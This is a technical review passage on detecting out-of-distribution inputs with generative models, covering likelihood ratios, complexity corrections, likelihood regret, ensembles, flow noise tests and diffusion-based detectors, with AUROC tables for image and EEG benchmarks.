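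The researchers would have to decide in advance how to choose checkpoints, without looking at the test outliers. They should also tune the sampler separately for each w, since FID can double with the wrong number of steps. Dual score matching would be a good density loss because it gives a normalised likelihood, so the experiment could measure both kinds of generative fit.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the AUROC varies between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two values of w at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 16 runs per value if the standard deviation between runs is 0.05. They need about 380 per value if it is 0.246, the spread that Elflein and colleagues found in AUPR.

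The smaller experiment is feasible. Du and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in one day on one GPU, so 16 runs at each of 11 values of w would take about 176 GPU-days. Testing more outlier sets would add little compute, because the same trained models can score all of them.

If there were a trade-off, AUROC would consistently rise and generative fit would worsen as w increased, by more than the variation between seeds. This might happen for some outlier sets and not others, so each set needs its own curve. If an intermediate w gave the best results for both, the two objectives would be helping each other over part of the range.

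Even a clear trade-off could come from the training method rather than the task. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with better negative samples or a larger network. If the new models improved on the old ones in both abilities, the original trade-off would have reflected a limit of the method.

A further version could use training images generated by a flow, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did. The true density would then be known, and its AUROC could be computed on every outlier set. If a trained model detected outliers worse than the true density, a better fit could still improve detection. If the true density detected them poorly, a perfect fit would not be enough, and the detection loss would have to move the energy away from the true density.

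## Keeping the model and changing the detection score

An engineer can keep a trained generative model unchanged and threshold something other than its likelihood. The model's samples and held-out likelihood stay the same, so detection can improve without worsening generative fit. The two-threshold detector of Kamkari and colleagues and the ratio of a full to a local PixelCNN both work this way. Most such methods also need something besides the model, and that addition sometimes accounts for most of the detection performance.

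### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the problem in genetics. A classifier that identifies bacteria from short pieces of DNA will encounter kinds that were still undiscovered when it was trained. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Its likelihood detected the new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, so an unfamiliar sequence could get a high likelihood from its overall composition alone.

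Their remedy is a second model of the same design, the background model, trained on damaged copies of the training data. They replace each letter or pixel value with a random other value with probability μ, usually between 0.1 and 0.2. This destroys specific patterns but roughly preserves the overall composition. The detection score is

log p_bg(x) − log p(x),

where p_bg is the density of the background model. Suppose an input has a background part and a content part that are independent of each other. Each log-likelihood is then a sum of two terms, and if both models predict the background equally well, those terms cancel. Only the comparison of the content is left.

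The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755 on the bacteria, where the best classifier-based method reached 0.697. It rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The method leaves the original model unchanged but roughly doubles the computation needed to train and to test each input. It also needs a good value of μ. Ren and colleagues chose μ using other outliers, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they show that simulated outliers also work.

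By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best possible detection score if the outliers are damaged training data. SVHN's house numbers are not damaged training images, so the lemma doesn't guarantee the result on SVHN. Kim and Yoon tested a likelihood ratio on ten pairs of image sets and found that it can also make detection worse. It scored 0.851 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.087 on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, where plain likelihood scored 0.979.

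Ren and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish real inputs from damaged ones. An ideal classifier would give the same ratio, but the trained one had an AUROC of only 0.455 on MNIST, compared with 0.973 for two generative models that used the same kind of damage and no extra regularisation. Ren and colleagues suggest that features for recognising damage do not generalise to other outliers. The discriminator that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained against uniform noise failed similarly. Modelling the two densities separately can therefore detect outliers better than training a classifier, even when both have the same optimum.

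### Subtracting a compressor's code length

An image compressor can take the place of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, noticed that the likelihoods of Glow and PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 closely follow the size of an image's compressed file, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.96. They therefore subtract that size:

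S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits and both terms are divided by the number of pixel values. A higher S is more suspicious.

This can reverse a wrong ranking, as the code lengths that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh measured with their local model show. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, and all figures are averages in bits per dimension.

| Images | Model | FLIF | S with FLIF | PNG | S with PNG |
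|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 4.19 | −0.94 | 5.87 | −2.62 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.93 | −0.80 | 5.68 | −3.55 |
| CelebA | 3.35 | 4.44 | −1.09 | 6.62 | −3.27 |

The model needs 1.12 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN house numbers than for CIFAR-10, so plain likelihood ranks SVHN as more normal. FLIF needs 1.26 fewer, so subtracting its code length makes SVHN more suspicious than CIFAR-10 by 0.14 bits per dimension, or 430 bits per image. PNG needs only 0.19 fewer, so subtracting its code length leaves the ranking wrong. The correction also weakens the detection of faces, which plain likelihood ranks as slightly more suspicious than CIFAR-10 images, because both compressors make them look more normal.

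Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal model that gives an image the probability 2^(−L(x)), where L is now in bits for the whole image. S is then the logarithm of a ratio, as in the method of Ren and colleagues, and using it amounts to assuming that, among outliers, an image is half as likely for every extra bit in its compressed file. This assumption suits flat or simple outliers. For complicated outliers, subtracting the code length can remove the difference that made them detectable. In Kim and Yoon's tests, the correction lowered the AUROC for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST from 0.979 to 0.341.

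With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950 with FLIF, 0.974 with JPEG2000 and 0.787 with PNG. With FLIF, they also raised the AUROC on CelebA faces from 0.621 to 0.863, so the averages in the table do not predict every case. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000. An engineer who doesn't know the outliers cannot tell which compressor to use.

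They suggest flagging an image whenever S is above zero, which means that the compressor compresses it better than the model does. In the table, every average is below zero, because the trained model compresses house numbers and faces better than FLIF does. A threshold of zero would accept most of these images, so in practice the threshold has to come from in-distribution data.

Serrà and colleagues also report that larger Glow models detect better, but their comparison may mix two compressors. They give an AUROC on SVHN of 0.765 for the smallest model and 0.950 for the largest, which would suggest that better fit helps detection once the correction is in place. However, they describe the comparison as using PNG, and 0.950 is their result for FLIF. If the smaller models did use PNG, AUROC with PNG barely improved with size, from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.787.

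The correction needs no training and costs one file compression per image, but it requires a suitable compressor, which many kinds of data lack.

### Re-encoding one input at a time

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) pose a separate problem because their likelihoods differ less between data sets. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) measured 4.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.63 on SVHN with a VAE. The gap was 0.49, compared with 1.40 for their Glow model. They also found that the background ratio and the complexity correction worked much less well on VAEs.

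A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which proposes a distribution of codes for an image, and a decoder, which turns codes into images. Xiao and colleagues keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder for a single test image, using gradient steps that raise the lower bound on its log-likelihood. The likelihood regret is the amount by which the bound improves:

regret(x) = (bound after adjustment) − (bound before).

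Training has already optimised the encoder for familiar images, so the expected improvement is small for them and larger for unfamiliar images. The AUROC rose from 0.165 to 0.999 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and from 0.161 to 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Xiao and colleagues describe the regret as a log ratio of two likelihoods, but the density of the image cancels out of it. For any proposed distribution of codes q, the bound equals

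log p(x) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)),

where p(z|x) is the exact distribution of the codes that could have produced x. The decoder stays fixed, so log p(x) is the same before and after. The regret is therefore the reduction in the second term, which measures how badly the encoder guessed. In their algorithm, Xiao and colleagues estimate both likelihoods more tightly by averaging over several codes. With enough codes, both estimates would approach the same log p(x) and the regret would vanish.

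The method therefore detects images that the encoder handles badly, whatever density the decoder gives them. A perfect encoder would make the method useless, even though the model's samples would stay the same. The adjustments apply to a temporary copy, so the trained model is unchanged, but each test image needs its own optimisation. Adjusting the whole generative model is risky, because a model tuned on a single image can easily overfit and give almost anything a high likelihood. Adjusting only the encoder limits this risk.

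### Disagreement between models

Independently trained models should agree about familiar inputs and may disagree about strange ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train five generative models from different random starting points and compute

(mean of log p(x)) − (variance of log p(x))

over the five. A low value is suspicious. No model changes, but training and testing cost five times as much.

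They found their own success puzzling. With ensembles of Gaussians, the quantity was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, as the likelihood does, so it should miss outliers that lie too close to the centre. Yet it detected SVHN. In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, the method trained on CIFAR-10 has an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN and 0.997 on CelebA.

Other researchers have not reproduced this. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. On the bacteria they got 0.628, almost the same as plain likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with five flow-matching models.

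One possible reason is that the formula depends on the units. Suppose the five log-likelihoods of an image have a standard deviation of 50 nats. The variance is then 2,500, enough to outweigh the average gap of about 2,290 nats between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the small Glow. In bits per dimension, the same standard deviation is 0.023 and the variance is 0.0006, which is negligible compared with a gap of 1.07. But units cannot explain everything, because Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances for familiar images and outliers overlapped heavily. The ensemble method is therefore weak evidence that a good generative model can also detect outliers.

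### Several statistics at once

An image can have an ordinary log-likelihood under a flow even though the two terms that add up to it, the log density of z and the volume term, are both unusual. Density of states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, therefore looks at the parts as well. Bomatter and colleagues describe a version with three statistics T₁, T₂ and T₃, namely the two terms and their sum. For each one, it fits a smooth one-dimensional density q to the values for training images. The detection score is

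−log q₁(T₁(x)) − log q₂(T₂(x)) − log q₃(T₃(x)).

Like the typicality test, the method treats an image as suspicious if its values are rare, whether high or low. It leaves the flow unchanged and adds little computation, but it shares the typicality test's weakness. Bomatter and colleagues found that the method flagged some of CIFAR-10's very plain images as the most suspicious of all.

Signal in the Noise uses the flow's latent vector z directly instead of the likelihood. A perfect flow maps in-distribution images to standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 values of z for each image should look like independent draws from the same bell curve. A single image therefore provides a large enough sample for a statistical test.

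Bomatter and colleagues run two tests. The Anderson–Darling test sorts the values of z and compares their distribution with the Gaussian one:

A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

where D is the number of values, z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, and Φ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian value is smaller. The other test looks for patterns. It computes the power of z at each frequency and divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. Pure noise gives a ratio of about 1, and a repeating pattern gives a higher one. To combine the tests, Bomatter and colleagues convert each result to its rank among held-out familiar images and take the higher rank.

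Suppose z alternates between +1 and −1. Its squares add up to 3,072, the average for Gaussian noise, so its density is typical. Both tests would still reject it, because no value lies near zero, where Gaussian values are most common, and all the power is at one frequency, which gives a ratio of about 55.

The table gives the AUROC that Bomatter and colleagues measured for several detection scores on the same data sets. They used PNG for the complexity correction.

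| Training set | OOD set | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Five-model ensemble | Density of states | Noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
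| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The noise tests are best or nearly best everywhere, although faces remain hard to detect after training on CIFAR-10. On the 19 kinds of artificial damage in CIFAR-10-C, they average 0.85, against 0.78 for density of states estimation and 0.59 for likelihood. They require no outliers and no second model. They also take less computation than the likelihood, because the flow only has to map the image to noise.

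The complexity correction fails badly when the model is trained on CelebA, doing worse than plain likelihood. Kim and Yoon found an AUROC of 0.800 for the correction on CelebA against SVHN, compared with 0.077 here. The two studies used different flows and may also have shrunk the face images differently, which would change how well the images compress.

### Why the noise tests work

The success of the noise tests depends on more than the density that the flow has learned, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that a well-fitted flow contains what a detector needs. A standard Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so inserting a fixed random rotation between the flow and its noise changes neither how often the flow generates each image nor the likelihood it gives that image. In the alternating example, however, every rotated value is a random mixture of 3,072 values of +1 and −1, so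 the result looks like ordinary Gaussian noise and both tests would accept it.

Two flows with identical generative fit can therefore give very different detectors. The tests work on real flows because the noise keeps some of the image's layout, as Kirichenko and colleagues also found. Bomatter and colleagues could see large plain backgrounds in the noise, even for CIFAR-10 images, which caused false alarms and shows that their flow does not fit its training data perfectly. Choi and colleagues had noticed a similar misfit in Glow. For their image sets, including CIFAR-10, the average distance of z from the origin was between 42 and 54 instead of about 55.4. Setting the threshold with held-out images still controls the false-alarm rate, but a poorer flow would miss more outliers.

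### Following a diffusion model's path

A diffusion model connects an image with noise through many intermediate steps, which offers more to measure than a single likelihood. In 2024, Heng and colleagues proposed a detector that uses how fast this path changes and how sharply it bends. Bomatter and colleagues point out that its results depended on how the images were resized. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, enlarging the smaller images gave an AUROC of 0.999, while shrinking the larger ones gave 0.502. Enlarging an image blurs it, so the detector was apparently responding to the blur.

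Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to reducing an image to one number at all. They tested several standard detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that each separated familiar images from most kinds of outlier, but that scores for different kinds of outlier overlapped. From the score alone, a user could not tell a damaged photograph, which might need repair, from a new kind of object, which might call for retraining.

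DISC, a method by Jaziri and colleagues, applies several similarity measures at many noise levels as a diffusion model denoises an image, and keeps all the results as a list. When the model was trained on butterflies, a measure of visual structure separated flipped and partly blacked-out pictures from normal ones, while a measure of perceptual similarity changed most sharply for other data sets such as CIFAR-10. They report that DISC matches or surpasses leading detectors and can also identify the type of outlier. The diffusion model is unchanged, but each image must go through many denoising steps.

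They support the approach with an extension of the theorem by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath. For almost any single statistic, at least two different outlier distributions produce the same distribution of values as the training data, so the statistic can neither detect them nor tell them apart. The same generally holds for a list of statistics, as long as different images can have the same values for every statistic on the list. Adding statistics reduces the number of outliers that a detector misses, but cannot bring it to zero.

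Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a similar idea to probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution from sums and products of simpler ones. Every node of a circuit is a distribution over some of the variables, so one input yields a list of likelihoods. The test compares the average list for a batch of inputs with the average expected under the circuit, which can be computed exactly and without held-out data. So far the test works only on batches and on discrete variables, and the experiments cover tabular data and MNIST digits.

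### Help from a pretrained network

Kim and Yoon's entropy-based method does not change the flow, but it relies on a large image classifier trained on ImageNet. The method adds more noise to an image the less it resembles the training images. The noise has standard deviation α(1 − λ), where α sets the overall strength and λ is the highest similarity between the classifier's features for the test image and those for any training image.

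On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. But λ alone gave 0.995, and it matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten data set pairs. This agrees with their finding that the method still works when the flow receives only the noise. Their results are good evidence that entropy drives the likelihood ranking, but not that the flow itself can distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

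Kim and Yoon also tested whether the flow adds anything when the similarity is unreliable. They replaced λ with random values that separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76. For models trained on SVHN, the full method then reached 0.78 to 0.82, so the flow did help. However, plain likelihood exceeds 0.99 on the same three pairs, so adding noise according to a poor similarity measure made detection much worse there.

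Ding and colleagues go further and replace the image model with a diffusion model trained on an encoder's features instead of pixels. They showed with CIFAR-10 that likelihood can then rank images correctly. In their ImageNet tests with a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the mean AUROC over four outlier sets was 0.952. Giving the diffusion model the predicted class as well raised it to 0.964, slightly above the best competing method at 0.962.

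The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of detector. With features from BiT, a convolutional network, the mean fell to 0.817, or 0.828 with the predicted class, while the best competitor reached 0.909. When Ding and colleagues treated tumour images as outliers among images of healthy tissue, the AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with one trained on ordinary photographs.

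Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, varying the model size, learning rate and training length. Models with better held-out likelihood generally detected outliers better. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath found the opposite in their experiment with pixels, which suggests that the conflict between fit and detection depends on the kind of data being modelled.

The diffusion model trains in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and can check 1,500 sets of features per second. But the method has no decoder, so generating images requires a separate model.

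### A test on brain recordings

Researchers developed most of these methods on a few pairs of image datasets, so testing them on other data is a useful check. In their study of EEG recordings, Bomatter and Gouk applied several detection scores to one flow-matching model. They also tested the energy of a classifier trained to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings. The table gives the AUROC for some of their alterations.

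| Alteration | Classifier's energy | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Noise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled at 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| 10% of channels shuffled | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| Bipolar reference scheme | 0.621 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| High-pass filter at 8 Hz | 0.684 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
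| Low-pass filter at 30 Hz | 0.511 | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.986 |
| Low-pass filter at 15 Hz | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The same model that rated heavily smoothed signals as more normal than real ones could detect them almost perfectly with a different detection score. Typicality and density of states estimation were enough to detect the strongest filtering, but not milder changes, which barely moved the likelihood out of its usual range. The results were similar on recordings from a second hospital, although density of states estimation narrowly beat the noise tests in two conditions.

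The benchmark may somewhat favour the noise tests. Both of its creators helped invent the tests, and many of the alterations change the balance of frequencies, which one of the two tests measures in the noise. But the tests also detected shuffled channels, and they needed no examples of any alteration.

Bomatter and Gouk then checked whether detection made the classifier safer to use. The classifier labelled 80.5% of the unaltered segments correctly. When they added an equal number of segments resampled at 200 Hz, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54% on the altered ones. They set the threshold of the noise tests on unaltered recordings, aiming for 1% false alarms. The tests rejected about half of the combined set, and accuracy on the rest was 80.7%. Rejecting the segments on which the classifier was least confident raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

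Among unaltered segments, though, the classifier's confidence predicted its mistakes better, because a recording can be ambiguous without being unusual. When both criteria were applied to the mixed segments, the classifier made predictions for 43.7% of them, and 84.1% of those predictions were correct.
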